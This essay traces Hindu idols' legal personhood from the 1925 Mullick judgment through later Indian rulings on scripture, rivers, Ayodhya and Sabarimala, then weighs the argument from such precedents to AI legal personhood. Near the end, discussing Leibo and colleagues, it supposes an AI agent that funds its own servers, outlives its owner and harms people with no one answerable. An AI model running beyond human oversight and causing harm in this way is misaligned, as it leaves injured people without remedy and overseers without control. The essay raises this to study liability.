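# Hindu idols as legal persons and the case for AI legal personhood

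## The 1925 Mullick case and what it decided

In Hindu law an idol can own land, receive gifts and go to court. The usual authority for this is Lord Shaw's judgment in *Pramatha Nath Mullick v. Pradyumna Kumar Mullick* (1925). A Calcutta family disputing where its household god should live had appealed to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, then the highest court of appeal for British India. Writers on artificial intelligence now cite the case to show that a legal person does not have to be human or conscious. Whether the law should extend personhood to a new kind of thing is a separate question, which the judges did not have to address because they took the idol's standing as given.

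A legal person is any entity that the law treats as able to hold rights or duties in its own name. Human beings are called natural persons, and all other legal persons are called juristic persons. A company, for example, can own a warehouse and owe a bank money in its own name, whoever its shareholders are. Shaw used the term "juristic entity" to mean the same thing as "juristic person".

The idol in these cases is an image that a worshipper has consecrated and that devotees then treat as a living being. Shaw quoted a Calcutta judge's 1922 account of the daily routine, in which attendants sweep the temple, replace yesterday's flowers, offer cooked and uncooked food, change the image's clothes and put it to rest, as a humble servant would look after the master of a house. To cover the ongoing cost, a founder commonly leaves an endowment, which here means property dedicated to the lasting worship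 of a deity. A human custodian, called the shebait, sees to the worship and manages the property.

### Why colonial courts gave idols standing

The legal problem was who owns property given to a god. Suppose a merchant gives a god a field. If the field belongs to the priest or the manager, he can sell it. If it still belongs to the merchant, his heirs can divide it and his creditors can seize it. To ensure that the field's rent continues to fund the worship, a court needs an owner who will not die and whose manager has no right to keep the rent for himself.

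Richard H. Davis, a historian of South Asian religion, has traced two views in Indian tradition on whether a god can own property. Inscriptions on medieval South Indian temples assume that the god living in the image owns the temple and its lands, and that priests, trustees and village assemblies act as the god's agents. Brahmin legal scholars were much more doubtful. Medhatithi, a ninth-century commentator, argued that gods cannot own anything in the direct sense, because they neither use wealth as they please nor protect it. In 1772 Warren Hastings, the British governor-general, decided to base the colonial legal system on indigenous law as far as possible, and his courts in time inherited the disagreement. Judges in the early nineteenth century mostly followed worshippers' beliefs. By the end of the century, on Davis's account, Indian jurists had turned to the Roman idea of the juristic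 person. They held that the deity owned the property in an "ideal sense", as an artificial person that stood for the donor's pious purpose. A judge could then enforce the gift without ruling on whether a god was present in the image.

Singh (2025), in *Juristic Personhood and Property*, ties the idol's legal status to the governance of Hindu property and argues that awarding personhood to an idol means awarding rights to the community behind it. Singh and Narasinga (2025), in *Property Rights through Theory and Practice*, describe the idol's personhood as a device courts used to resolve disputes inside Hindu religious establishments. The Mullick litigation fits that description well, because everyone involved belonged to one family and revered the same god. But Singh's argument is somewhat harder to apply, because the community behind the idol had split, and a judge who awarded it rights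 would still have to decide which member to believe.

### The family and the deed

Mutty Lal Mullick, a wealthy Hindu of Calcutta, consecrated an idol, the Thakur Radha Shamsunder, in a room of his house. The Thakur had two companions, a female idol regarded as his consort and a sacred stone, but Shaw referred only to the Thakur for simplicity. Mutty Lal died in 1846, leaving a widow, Ranganmoni, and a two-year-old adopted son, Jadulal. In his will he told Ranganmoni to draw 600 rupees a month for the worship until Jadulal turned twenty, when Jadulal would take over the whole estate and the religious duties. He also listed the idols among his possessions, alongside land, diamonds, brass vessels and shawls, and that list caused trouble seventy years later.

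Jadulal rebuilt the family house and put up a separate building, a thakurbari or god's house, for the deities. In April 1888 he dedicated this building by deed to the Thakur's use. Under the deed, nobody was to remove the Thakur "on any account" until the family had provided another thakurbari of the same or greater value. Ranganmoni, who died in 1891, left the idol a further endowment of about 100,000 rupees.

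Jadulal died in 1894. His three sons, Anath, Pramatha and Manmatha, divided the estate and set up separate households. Later litigation produced a scheme under which, from April 1910, each branch took charge of the worship for a year at a time. Pramatha had built a house some way off, and he took the idol there for his turns in 1911 and 1914. Nobody suggested that the worship had suffered. By 1917, Anath had died and his son Pradyumna had come of age. Twelve days before Pramatha's next turn, Pradyumna objected to his moving the idol again. Manmatha sided with Pradyumna, and Pramatha sued them both.

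The trial judge, Greaves, found for Pramatha in 1922. He reasoned that Mutty Lal, who founded the worship, had said nothing about where the idol must stay, so no later shebait could bind his successors on the matter. The appeal bench of the Calcutta High Court reversed him a year later. In *Pradyumna Kumar Mullik vs Pramatha Nath Mullik*, Richardson (1923) thought the condition attached to the building was for the Thakur's benefit when Jadulal, as shebait, accepted the building on the Thakur's behalf. The condition guaranteed a suitable home and spared the god "undignified journeys from one place to another" as the family went on dividing. Pramatha had complained of humiliation and pain of mind, but Richardson replied that only the Thakur's interests counted. He also gave little weight, "in these days of motor cars", to the suggestion that the women of Pramatha's family would find it awkward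 to make their offerings at a distance.

### What the Privy Council reasoned

Lord Shaw, Lord Blanesburgh, Sir John Edge and Ameer Ali heard the further appeal and gave judgment on 28 April 1925. One database gives the date as 25 April, but that was a Saturday, and the Bombay Law Reporter text has 28 April. Some databases file the case under the Bombay High Court, probably because the Bombay Law Reporter reprinted it, but that court was not involved.

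Shaw began by stating that a Hindu idol is a juristic entity that can sue and be sued. Its standing rests on Hindu religious custom and the courts' recognition of that custom. Shaw thought it unnecessary to quote authorities for a doctrine so "firmly established". The doctrine predates the case, though later writers sometimes treat the case as the moment when an idol became a person. Richardson had called the idol a juristic entity two years earlier, in a judgment against Pramatha, and the Privy Council itself had spoken in 1889 of a god and "those who speak for him on earth". The Mullick judgment added a short, quotable statement of the doctrine from the highest court.

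An idol cannot act for itself, so someone must act for it. Shaw gave the shebait, by analogy, the powers of a manager of an infant heir's estate. The comparison covers only what the shebait may do, which is manage the idol's property for the idol's benefit. It does not imply that the idol has a child's mind, or any mind. Unlike an infant heir, who can grow up and call the manager to account, an idol never comes of age, so any check on the shebait has to come from other people or from a court.

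The analogy does explain how something can be a legal person while doing nothing. Shaw described the duties of piety as duties owed "to something existing", which in the eye of the law has the status of "a separate persona". Legal theorists would say the idol holds a claim-right, meaning that someone else owes it a duty. They would also class it as a passive legal person, which can be owed duties and hold protections or property without needing to act, as an infant can. An active legal person can act in law, for instance by making contracts, or bear responsibility. In the Mullick case only humans acted, and they did so in the idol's name.

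The side that wanted the idol to stay where it was argued that it was property. If Mutty Lal had owned the idols outright and left them to Jadulal, then Jadulal could attach any condition he liked to them, including the ban on removal. In the High Court the objectors' counsel, B. L. Mitter, relied on the list in the will. When the judges pressed him on how far this argument went, he conceded that Jadulal could have thrown the idols into the river. Both courts rejected the argument. Richardson allowed that the material image might count as movable property for some purposes, and that the office of shebait was a kind of property, but he distinguished both from the deity as a legal entity. Shaw rejected any argument that would reduce a family idol to "a mere movable chattel" and held that its custodian has no power to destroy, degrade or injure it. He also had to address an older Calcutta case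 in which a family had handed its idol over to relatives. He pointed out that the family could no longer afford the worship, all its members agreed, and the transfer kept the worship going, so the shebait had acted for the idol's good, as a manager should.

The remaining issue was the deed of 1888, on which the two courts disagreed. Both took the Thakur to be the recipient of Jadulal's gift. Richardson concluded that the Thakur had to accept the gift's conditions, since a deity would set the worst of examples by accepting a present and then refusing to honour a valid condition. Shaw read the deed as dedicating the building to the idol, not as dedicating the idol itself. He went on to say, in the best-known line of the judgment, that "the will of the idol in regard to location must be respected". If the shebait, in the course of proper administration, thinks that the god should move, the law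 treats this as the god's own will, expressed through a guardian, and gives effect to it.

Shaw added a proviso that the shebait's acts must be consistent with reverent and proper worship by the members of the family who serve the idol. This matters because the idol's wishes can be learned only from its guardian. The idol's will is a legal fiction, something the law treats as true for a practical purpose although it is not literally true (the Mullicks, as worshippers, may well have disagreed). Without the proviso, "the will of the idol" would mean whatever the shebait preferred. Shaw also never discussed Richardson's test of benefit to the Thakur, so he did not explain why an earlier guardian's beneficial bargain should give way to a later guardian's change of mind.

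### The order, and who spoke for the idol

The Privy Council set aside both decrees, the one for Pramatha and the one against him, and sent the case back to the High Court. It did not declare that he could take the idol home, although it was his turn as shebait and Shaw had rejected the defendants' only objection by reading the deed in Pramatha's favour. The idol was to appear by "a disinterested next friend appointed by the Court", a next friend being someone who conducts a lawsuit for a party that cannot act for itself, such as a child. The women of the family were to join the suit, and the High Court was to see to a scheme for regulating the worship. Each side had to bear its own costs.

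Summaries of the case tend to report that the idol is a juristic entity but leave out the appointment of a separate representative for it. That appointment matters a great deal because legal personhood alone had not given the idol one, even though the family had litigated over its home for eight years and both sides and two courts had professed concern for its interests. Shaw observed that the contest had really been about the individual rights of rival shebaits, although its result "might conceivably vitally affect" the idol's interests. Richardson had already asked, supposing the Thakur had to choose between two homes, "which of the shebaits is to speak for him?" Counsel had proposed a majority vote among them. The Privy Council instead brought in someone with no stake in the quarrel.

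The women's position was similar, except that they could have spoken for themselves if anyone had asked them. Jadulal's deed barred them from serving as shebait but left them free to worship. Shaw thought their exclusion from management was a reason their interests might need special protection. He also took their access to the worship much more seriously than Richardson had.

*The Personality of an Idol* (Duff, 1927) recalled that the case briefly caught the public's fancy in the spring of 1925 and that *The Times* gave it a leading article, while English lawyers hardly noticed. In Calcutta, litigants soon tried to turn the order for a next friend into a general rule. In *Upendra Nath Ghose And Ors. vs Baikuntha Nath Ghose And Ors*, another family dispute over a deity, the defendants argued that the suit must fail because neither the deity nor the women of the family were parties to it.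 Mukerji (1928) disagreed. The Mullick idol had a fixed abode and a fund for its worship, and the result might have affected either. In the Ghose family's suit, no property of the deity was at risk, and the relatives were only arguing over who might worship it and when. Mukerji held that such a suit could go ahead without a next friend, though its result would not bind any women of the family who were not parties to it.

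## How later courts extended the doctrine and where they stopped

The Privy Council sent the Mullick dispute back to Calcutta without saying whether the legal person was the image, the god, or the worship that Mutty Lal had founded. The choice matters when an image breaks, or when a donor dies before the image is made. It matters more once litigants ask a court to treat a book, a river or a plot of land in the same way. Indian judges had begun to make that choice before 1925, and the Supreme Court of India gave the fullest account of it in *M Siddiq (D) Thr Lrs Versus Mahant Suresh Das & Ors* (2019). That case concerned about 1,500 square yards of land in Ayodhya, in northern India. Many Hindus revere the site as the birthplace of the god Ram, and a mosque stood there until a crowd destroyed it in 1992.

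### The purpose behind the image

In one of the older cases that the Ayodhya judges relied on, a Hindu who died in 1890 had left property to trustees to set up an image of the goddess Kali, named after his mother, and pay for its worship. Hindu law was supposed to allow gifts only to sentient beings, and the image did not exist when he died. It was not consecrated until 1894. Five judges of the Calcutta High Court upheld the gift anyway. "The pious purpose is still the legatee," wrote Chief Justice Jenkins, meaning that the purpose received the property and the image was only a way of carrying it out. In another Calcutta case, a river swept away an image of Shiva for whose worship a maharaja had set aside land. The maharaja put up a new image in the same village, but the family that held the land as shebaits refused to serve it because the original was gone. The court held that the endowment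 continued despite the loss of the original image.

From such cases the Ayodhya judges took the rule that legal personality attaches to the donor's pious purpose, and that the idol is the visible thing in which the law locates it. An idol may break, or worshippers may sink it in water as part of a ritual, and the legal person continues to exist. (The judgment wavers a little on whether the person is the purpose or the idol as its embodiment, but little seems to depend on this.)

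The god is not the owner either. In 1969, when the Supreme Court held that the authorities could tax an idol through its shebaits, Justice Ramaswami wrote that "neither God nor any supernatural being could be a person in law". An English court gave a practical reason in 1991, in a dispute over a bronze Shiva dug up in Tamil Nadu and sold in London. If all Hindu gods are manifestations of one Supreme Being, the same person would be both plaintiff and defendant in a lawsuit between two temples.

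The Supreme Court held in 1956 that the worshippers are the beneficiaries of the arrangement, and the Ayodhya judges repeated this. In 1904 a Madras judge suggested that courts could treat the community of worshippers as the legal person instead, with no practical difference. Courts chose the idol largely because devotees already treated it as a person.

Lord Shaw had told courts to respect "the will of the idol". The 2019 judges departed considerably from this, writing that an object, even after it becomes a legal person, "cannot express any will" and only represents the interests of human beings. Their version helps with a problem Shaw left open, how to judge a shebait's conduct, because a court can compare that conduct with the founder's purpose and the needs of worshippers.

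The judges also limited an idol's rights to those it needs to protect its endowment and its worship. They compared idols with ships, which courts allow creditors to sue directly because the owner may be abroad and the ship may soon leave port. A ship is a legal person for that purpose and few others. Likewise, the judges wrote, juristic personality "does not automatically grant an ensemble of legal rights".

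A deity may not be a legal person without an endowment. The Allahabad High Court recently turned away devotees who had sued on a deity's behalf, according to the legal news site LiveLaw. Nobody had ever installed the idol, and the supposed endowment was in substance a private gift. The Kali case also had no idol at first, but the will had clearly dedicated the property to worship.

### The Sikh scripture

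If the purpose matters more than the object, the object does not have to be an idol. In *Shriomani Gurudwara Prabandhak Committee, Amritsar Vs. Shri Som Nath Dass & Ors*, Misra (2000) had to decide whether the Guru Granth Sahib, the Sikh holy book, could own land. A revenue officer, relying on a 1921 official order, had listed the book as the owner in the land records. Many years later, 56 people asked for a declaration that the property was a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship, and others objected. The High Court held that the entry was void because the book was not a juristic person. Misra, writing for two judges of the Supreme Court, disagreed.

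Misra's test was social need. He wrote that the law recognises juristic persons for "subserving the needs and faith of the society", and that such a person "may be any entity, living inanimate, objects or things". He relied on the Sikh belief that the last human Guru named the Guru Granth Sahib as his successor. Sikhs revere the book as a living Guru and give money and land to the gurdwaras that house it. Misra did not argue that the book was a kind of idol, since Sikhism rejects idol worship.

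Taken literally, this test excludes very little, because almost anything that enough people revere would pass. But the case was narrow, involving property already in the book's name and a committee of Sikhs ready to manage it. The Ayodhya judges later read the decision narrowly too, reasoning that the land needed an owner, Sikhism had no idols, and the book was the obvious alternative. They also pointed out that Misra had not made land itself a person.

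### The Ganges and the Yamuna

In 2017 a High Court took the broad reading. Mohd Salim, a resident of the Himalayan state of Uttarakhand, had brought a public interest petition, a suit that people may bring on behalf of others. He complained of encroachments on government land and said the authorities had failed to set up a management board for the Ganges. The court ordered action in December 2016, but by the following March a water ministry official was telling the judges that neither of the two states involved would cooperate. On 20 March, Justices Rajiv Sharma and Alok Singh declared the Ganges, the Yamuna and all their tributaries legal persons, "with all corresponding rights, duties and liabilities of a living person".

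The judges in the Ganga and Yamuna case relied heavily on the idol cases. Their judgment, reprinted in Law Web's *Whether Ganga and Yamuna Rivers are juristic person?* (2017), contains long extracts from four decisions: the 1969 tax case, a case about gifts to two deities, Misra's decision, and one that allowed a deity to sue as a pauper. The judges repeated Misra's sentences about the needs and faith of society almost word for word and concluded that the rivers must be persons too. They also cited the constitution's provisions on protecting the environment. They did not cite the Mullick case, although one extract includes the old comparison between a shebait and the manager of an infant heir's estate.

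But in most of those cases somebody had given property away and the court needed an owner for it, whereas nobody had dedicated the Ganges to anything. The order did not say whether the river owned its bed, its water or any money, so it is hard to tell what the river could have claimed beyond protection that officials were already supposed to provide. The judges' real reason seems to have been desperation, as they thought the rivers were about to disappear and ordinary orders had failed.

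The judges were also careless about who would speak for the rivers. The Privy Council had wanted a disinterested representative even for a household idol, but the judges named three officials to act in the place of parents: the director of the national programme for cleaning the Ganges, the chief secretary of Uttarakhand, and the state's advocate general, who would represent the rivers in all legal proceedings. Earlier in the same judgment, they had called the two states' conduct "a sign of non-governance". Any claim on behalf of the Ganges against Uttarakhand would have had to go through the state's own lawyer.

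Later that month, the same court also declared two Himalayan glaciers legal persons and ruled that harm to them would count as harm to human beings, according to Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, a database of environmental rulings.

Uttarakhand did not want to be a guardian and appealed, worried that it might have to pay for lives and property lost when the rivers flooded. The worry was reasonable, since the order gave the rivers liabilities as well as rights. An idol can pay its taxes out of its endowment, but a river with no property cannot compensate flood victims, who would naturally turn to the officials in charge of it.

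Floods had killed hundreds of people in the region a few years earlier, soon after a dam project forced a temple of the goddess Dhara Devi to move. Local residents blamed the goddess's anger, and the dam company called the disaster an act of God. The tribunal that heard the victims' claim accepted neither explanation and held the company liable for skimping on precautions. The victims could win because there was a company to sue, and it is not obvious that making the river a defendant would have helped anyone.

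MediaVigil's *Misreporting on rivers juristic, legal persons and living entities* (2017) records that on 7 July 2017 the Supreme Court stayed the Ganges order in a single sentence. The stay suspended the declaration while the appeal was pending, but the Court did not hold that a river cannot be a person.

New Zealand also made a river a legal person, but its legislators first worked out who would speak for it and what it would own. Its Parliament passed the bill for the Whanganui River five days before the Ganges ruling (Narain 2017, *Indian Court Recognizes Rivers as Legal Entities*). The law settled long-standing Māori claims and created an office for two people, one nominated by the Māori tribes with interests in the river and the other by the government, who act and speak in the river's name. It also transferred the government's share of the riverbed to the river.

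### The birthplace at Ayodhya

The claim that land could be a person reached the Supreme Court of India through a suit filed in 1989. A next friend had sued in the name of two plaintiffs, the deity Ram and the place of his birth. The deity's personhood was the easier question, and even Rajeev Dhavan, counsel for the Muslim side, accepted it. The judges recognised the deity as a juristic person without evidence of a formal gift, because the long history of worship was enough to show a purpose that needed protection.

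K. Parasaran and C. S. Vaidyanathan, counsel for the two plaintiffs, argued that devotees worship the ground as well as the idols on it, so the ground must also be a person. If it were, nobody could own or divide it. Nor could anyone gain title to it through long occupation, as the law of adverse possession normally allows, so the centuries in which the mosque stood there could not have supported a claim to the land. Counsel cited the Mullick case to show that a deity is indivisible. Their argument would have ruled out any division of the site, including the High Court's 2010 split into three shares, one of them for the Muslim side.

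The judges refused to treat the land as a legal person, mainly because doing so would wipe out all competing claims "purely on the basis of the faith and belief of the devotees". They wrote that courts had developed the doctrine to protect endowed property, "not to confer upon the property legal impregnability", and called the argument a "trojan horse". They drew on a 1940 Privy Council decision in a case where a mosque was one of the plaintiffs. The Privy Council had warned that if a building is a legal person, "it is not property but an owner of property", and the usual time limits on claims to it might no longer apply.

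It was also unclear where the person would begin and end. A deed of gift describes the land it covers, but believers may disagree about the extent of a holy place. Counsel suggested using the path worshippers walk around the site, but the judges answered that people walk it to worship, not to mark a boundary. One of the High Court judges had wondered in 2010 whether, on this reasoning, the entire Ganges might qualify as a person. The Supreme Court similarly feared that every place where a god is said to have married or departed for heaven might qualify. It left some room for natural objects, such as a rock or an ice formation in the shape of a god, because their visible form sets them apart from their surroundings.

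The judges also reasoned that the law did not need a new legal person, because ordinary property law could decide who had title, and courts could already protect worshippers' access and deal with bad managers. They added that the state had to stay neutral, so ways of worship found mainly in one religion should not defeat the property claims of people outside it. They wrote that courts cannot reduce title to a question of "which community's faith is stronger".

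The judges also stressed that nobody had ever dedicated this land. That reason is weaker than the others, since they had just recognised the deity without a dedication. But recognising the land as a legal person would have decided who owned the site, which recognising the deity did not do.

The Hindu side won the site even though the court did not treat the land as a legal person. The court found that the Hindu parties had the better evidence of continuous worship. It ordered the government to set up a trust to build a temple there, and to give five acres elsewhere to the Sunni Waqf Board, which had claimed the site for Muslims. The Nirmohi Akhara, a religious order, claimed to be the deity's shebait, but the court rejected this.

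### Sabarimala and the constitution

A year earlier, in 2018, the Supreme Court had heard an argument for a different kind of extension. Sabarimala, a hill temple in Kerala, did not admit women between the ages of ten and fifty, because its god, Ayyappan, is said to have vowed to remain celibate. When the ban was challenged, an advocate named J. Sai Deepak argued on behalf of a group of devotees that Ayyappan had rights of his own. He said that Ayyappan could decide whom to let in because he owned the temple, and that he also had a person's constitutional rights to follow his religion and to keep his privacy, including the conditions of his vow. If the temple's managers failed to defend these rights, Sai Deepak argued, the god's devotees could sue for him.

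Until then, deities had held rights in private law, which covers matters such as property and contracts. Constitutional rights are stronger because they bind the state and can override legislation. Of the five judges, only Justice Chandrachud responded to the argument, and he rejected it in about three pages. He held that being a juristic person for some purposes did not give a deity constitutional rights, and that a religious denomination's right to manage its own affairs belongs to groups of people. He added that the women's right not to be excluded would have prevailed in any case. The court struck down the ban by four votes to one. Even the dissenting judge, Indu Malhotra, relied on the right of worshippers to worship Ayyappan in his celibate form, not on any right of the deity.

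One explanation for why divine personhood stopped at private law is that a deity can receive gifts and suffer neglect, which private law can deal with, but cannot act. Constitutional rights are tied to citizenship, which involves acting for oneself. By recognising deities only in private law, judges could respect worshippers' beliefs without treating gods as citizens.

This argument has some merit, but an infant cannot act for itself either and still has constitutional rights. It may matter more that somebody has to say what Ayyappan wants, and that those who claimed to know were using his supposed rights against other people. Devotees disagree about what a god wants. Trupti Desai, a religious activist who campaigned for women to enter Sabarimala and other temples, said of a similar rule elsewhere that she refused to accept that the god had wanted it.

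The 2018 judgment led to months of protest and a review, and the court referred the wider questions to nine judges. The reference covers Muslim and Parsi disputes as well as Hindu ones, according to *क्या परंपरा के नाम पर महिलाओं के अधिकार रुकेंगे?* ("Will women's rights be blocked in the name of tradition?") (Rajput, 2026). The judges reserved their verdict on 14 May 2026. On 25 November, Justice B. V. Nagarathna said the verdict was likely by 18 December, as reported in *Sabarimala case* (Mohanty, 2026). The reference concerns women's rights and the freedom of religious communities, so the verdict could change the law on temple entry without mentioning the rights of deities. For now, Chandrachud's answer on deities' rights stands, although he was the only judge to give one.

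Judges have been fairly flexible about what can be a legal person but much stricter about the purpose of making it one. They accepted an idol or a book when there was worship or property to protect and there had to be a legal owner. They resisted when the new person's rights would have settled a dispute between people simply by outranking one side's claims, as at Ayodhya and Sabarimala. The Ganges order had a worthy purpose, but it gave the rivers unlimited liabilities and guardians who did not want the role.

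## The argument from idols, corporations and rivers to AI

The Supreme Court of India suspended the Ganges order and refused to treat the land at Ayodhya as a person, but that still leaves plenty of legal persons that are not human. Writers on AI use them as counterexamples to a common assumption, that only a human being, or at least something with a mind, can be a person in law. The argument has four steps:

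1. Hindu idols, corporations and some rivers are legal persons.
2. None of them is human, and none is conscious.
3. So a legal person need not be human or conscious.
4. So the fact that an AI system is not human, and may not be conscious, does not by itself bar it from legal personhood.

The reasoning is valid and the premises are hard to dispute. A worshipper might object to the second premise, since devotees treat a consecrated idol as a living being, but Indian courts base the idol's legal status on the donor's purpose, not on any mind in the idol. Whether the first premise holds depends on the country. Indian law treats idols as persons and New Zealand's Parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person, but neither example binds other countries, so the argument shows what a legal system can do.

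It also shows rather little about AI in particular, because the same four steps would clear the way for a teapot. Anyone who thinks the law *should* make an AI system a person needs a further premise:

5. Legal personhood for the AI system would serve some purpose, and serve it well enough to be worth the costs.

*Legal Personhood of Potential People* (Kalantry, 2025) uses a test from the legal scholar Jessica Berg, under which that purpose could be of two kinds. The entity may have its own interests that deserve protection, as an animal that can suffer does, or its personhood may benefit human beings, as a company's does. Kalantry thinks today's AI meets neither condition. Others disagree, and the example of idols can't show who is right, because the fifth premise is about AI.

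### What each precedent adds

A single non-human, unconscious person would be enough to refute the assumption. Having three makes it harder to explain them all away.

The corporation is the most familiar, and its purpose is the clearest. As Kalantry explains, it lets investors pool their money and limit their losses, and it gives anyone the company harms somebody to sue. A company is also an active legal person that signs contracts and pays damages. People have largely forgotten that this once seemed odd. In 1809 John Marshall, Chief Justice of the United States, was still puzzling over whether "that mere legal entity" could sue in its own name. But unlike an AI system, which has no members, a corporation consists of human beings, or at least has them as its shareholders and directors, so a sceptic can say that its rights are really theirs, held in a convenient form.

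The Mullick family's Thakur, an idol, had no shareholders, yet it had its own house and fund, which a guardian managed. People benefited from this arrangement as worshippers, not as parts of the idol. Idols matter to the argument mainly because they show that a thing can own property and go to court even if it is not a group of people and does nothing.

People create corporations by registering them and idols by consecrating them, but nobody created the Whanganui River. Its status shows that a natural thing can also be a legal person. An AI system is manufactured, so in this respect it is less like the river than like a corporation or an idol. The way the river gained its status may be more useful to the argument, because New Zealand's legislators designed that status for one particular river, with its own guardians and property, and did not have to pretend that the river was a kind of company.

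Advocates of AI personhood often want personhood for an entity that has no members but makes contracts and answers for its conduct. None of the three offers this combination, since corporations do these things through people, and idols and rivers hardly do them at all.

### Salmond's imaginary being

The theory behind the argument predates the writing on AI. John Salmond, a New Zealand jurist whose textbook Indian judges often quote, defined a person as any being "whom the law regards as capable of rights and duties". He thought there was no limit to the kinds of legal person the law could create. It could even attribute personality to "a purely imaginary being" and still achieve the intended practical results. In practice the law always attributes personality to something real, such as a group, a fund or a building, because people find that easier to think and talk about.

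The Ayodhya judges quoted these passages with approval. Kankanala's *Inventorship of AI Technologies (DABUS)*, a legal filing against an AI system's claim to be an inventor, reproduces them at length. The judges agreed that in theory anything can be a legal person, even an abstract idea. Whether to personify a ship, an idol or a tree was a question of "what is legally expedient".

On this view consciousness was never the test, so an AI's lack of it is irrelevant. But Salmond also wrote that no being can have rights unless it can have interests that other people's acts may affect, so a sceptic could argue that a program with no interests has no rights. This objection is weaker than it seems, because Salmond went on to define a person as any being "to whom the law attributes a capability of interests". If the law can attribute personality to a thing, it can presumably attribute interests too.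 Lord Shaw did something similar when he worried about the interests of the Thakur without asking whether it could feel anything.

The same judgment gives examples of human beings who were not legal persons. A slave in Rome was for centuries a thing that others could own, and slaves in the French colonies became legal persons only through a statute of 1833. So being human has been neither necessary nor sufficient for legal personhood. The judges remarked that legal systems had used the power to deny personality for "fundamental breaches of human rights", which is a reason to be wary of saying that the law may do as it pleases. Salmond's claim is about what the law can do, and that includes denying personality to slaves.

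### From trees to computers

The American law professor Christopher Stone brought this way of thinking to a wide audience in *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), which proposed giving legal rights to forests, oceans and rivers. He wrote that streams' inability to speak was no reason to deny them rights, because corporations, infants and universities cannot speak in court either, and lawyers speak for them. He argued that anyone who saw a natural object in danger should be able to ask a court to appoint a guardian for it.

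This is very close to what the Privy Council had ordered for the Mullick idol. Yet Stone's list of "inanimate right-holders" already known to lawyers includes trusts, corporations, joint ventures, municipalities, partnerships, nation-states and ships, but not idols. He mentioned computers in a footnote, saying he trusted readers to see how far his analysis applied to "humanoids, computers, and so forth".

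Stone also argued that a thing holds a right only if it can bring a legal action, the court must take injury to the thing itself into account, and the remedy must benefit it. He imagined a polluter who does $10,000 of damage to a stream each year while the landowners who sue lose only $3,000. Under the ordinary law, the court awards the landowners $3,000, and the polluter may find it cheaper to pay and keep polluting. If the stream held rights, a guardian could claim the full cost of restoring it and spend the money on the stream.

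An idol can meet all three conditions. An AI system could meet the first as soon as a legislature said so, but the condition concerning injury is harder to meet. Stone was confident he could tell from yellowing and dry blades that his lawn needed water. It is unclear what the equivalent signs would be for a computer program, or whether switching one off would injure it.

In a 1992 article, Lawrence Solum, another American law professor, considered whether an AI could serve as a trustee and whether it could claim constitutional rights. His examples of non-human persons included corporations, ships and Roman temples. He also mentioned an Indian case, which Stone had recently recounted, in which an appellate court appointed counsel for a family idol during a dispute over its custody. This is recognisably the Mullick case, although that case involved a next friend, which is not quite the same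 as counsel. The idol thus seems to have entered the literature on AI through environmental law.

### A patent for a juridical person

Indian writers could argue directly from idols to AI. Ganguli (2024), an intellectual property consultant, does so from the Ayodhya judgment in *Recognising generative and autonomous AI as a 'juridical person'*. The paper responded to a campaign by Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist who had applied for patents around the world and named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. The UK Supreme Court had ruled against Thaler in 2023. South Africa had granted a patent, but its patent office does not examine the substance of applications.

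Ganguli bases his case on India's Patents Act of 1970 and on the idol cases, from Shaw's statement of the doctrine to the Supreme Court's recognition of the deity Ram in 2019. The Act does not define "person" except to say that the word includes the government, and it does not say that an inventor must be a natural person. If courts can recognise an idol as a juridical person, Ganguli reasons, they can do the same for "generative and autonomous AI". The AI would then qualify under the Act as an inventor and could apply for a patent alone or with others.

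The idol cases support AI ownership of patents much better than AI inventorship. Idols receive and hold property, so an AI system with the same status could in principle own a patent that a human managed. But an inventor has to have done something, and no court has had to decide whether an idol made anything. Ganguli repeats the judges' warning that the purpose of personhood sets its limits, but his own statement of that purpose is fairly vague. He wants the law to keep up with a fast-moving technology and make the most of it. A patent in the name of a person or company might do that just as well.

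Kankanala quoted the same judgment to support the opposite conclusion in a filing against Thaler's Indian application. Kankanala argued that a legal person must be recognised by a legislature or a court, and that none in India has recognised a machine. The two readings are compatible, because Ganguli was writing about what Indian courts could do and Kankanala about what they had done.

The Indian Patent Office (2026) refused the application on 15 April 2026. It held that an inventor must be able to own rights, assign them to someone else and have a legal representative after death. Thaler's agent suggested that the AI could, if required, sign the paperwork proving Thaler's right to apply, but the office was not persuaded. The office also held that juristic persons exist only where a statute recognises them, and gave corporations, governments, societies and trusts as examples.

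That last point is too sweeping, because Shaw made clear that idols owe their standing to custom and to judges. The order does not mention idols. Part of its reasoning is also circular, since it holds that DABUS cannot be a person because it cannot own property, and that it cannot own property because the law does not treat it as a person. Still, an official examining a patent application for a food container is not the right authority to create a new kind of legal person, and the office found the container obvious anyway. In a commentary on the refusal, Borthakur (2026) calls it defensible under the Act but thinks it shows how far patent law assumes a human inventor.

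Thyagarajan reported in *Can AI be considered inventor under patent law?* that Thaler has appealed to the Delhi High Court, which in July 2026 asked the Patent Office to respond. Ganguli's argument remains untested until a court considers the comparison with idols.

### Personhood in parts

Ganguli asks for a status and then works out what follows from it. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, start instead with the obligations. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), they describe personhood as a bundle of obligations, made up of those society owes the entity (its rights) and those the entity owes society (its responsibilities). They take the idea of splitting the bundle from the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on property, where a farmer, for example, can be entitled to work a field but not to sell it. An AI system could likewise be subject to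 legal penalties without having a vote. They think the useful question is which obligations to attach to which AI systems, and why.

Their main example of responsibilities comes from shipping. Suppose an AI agent earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. Then it harms someone, and there is nobody to sue. When a ship's owner is out of reach, maritime law lets the injured party sue the ship itself. If the owner does not settle the claim, the court can seize and sell the ship. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could similarly seize an AI agent's funds or "arrest" its software.

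Stone shows how far courts have taken this with an American case of 1844, in which pirates had used a ship without its owners' knowledge or consent. The government still condemned and sold the ship, on the theory that the vessel had committed the offence. An AI agent could similarly be liable without proof that a programmer was at fault. But a court can find a ship in a harbour and sell it. The scheme would work for AI only if a court could find the agent and the agent had something to take. Leibo and colleagues accept the first condition. They say an AI person must be "addressable", meaning that it has a stable identity, perhaps through official registration or a cryptographic key.

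Their example for rights is the Whanganui River, which Māori tribes regard as an ancestor to whom they owe care. Their AI example is a family that for decades consults an AI trained on a dead grandmother's diaries, messages and videos. Her great-grandchildren might come to feel that they have duties to it. An idol would fit on the rights side of the scheme, since people owe it a great deal and it owes very little in return.

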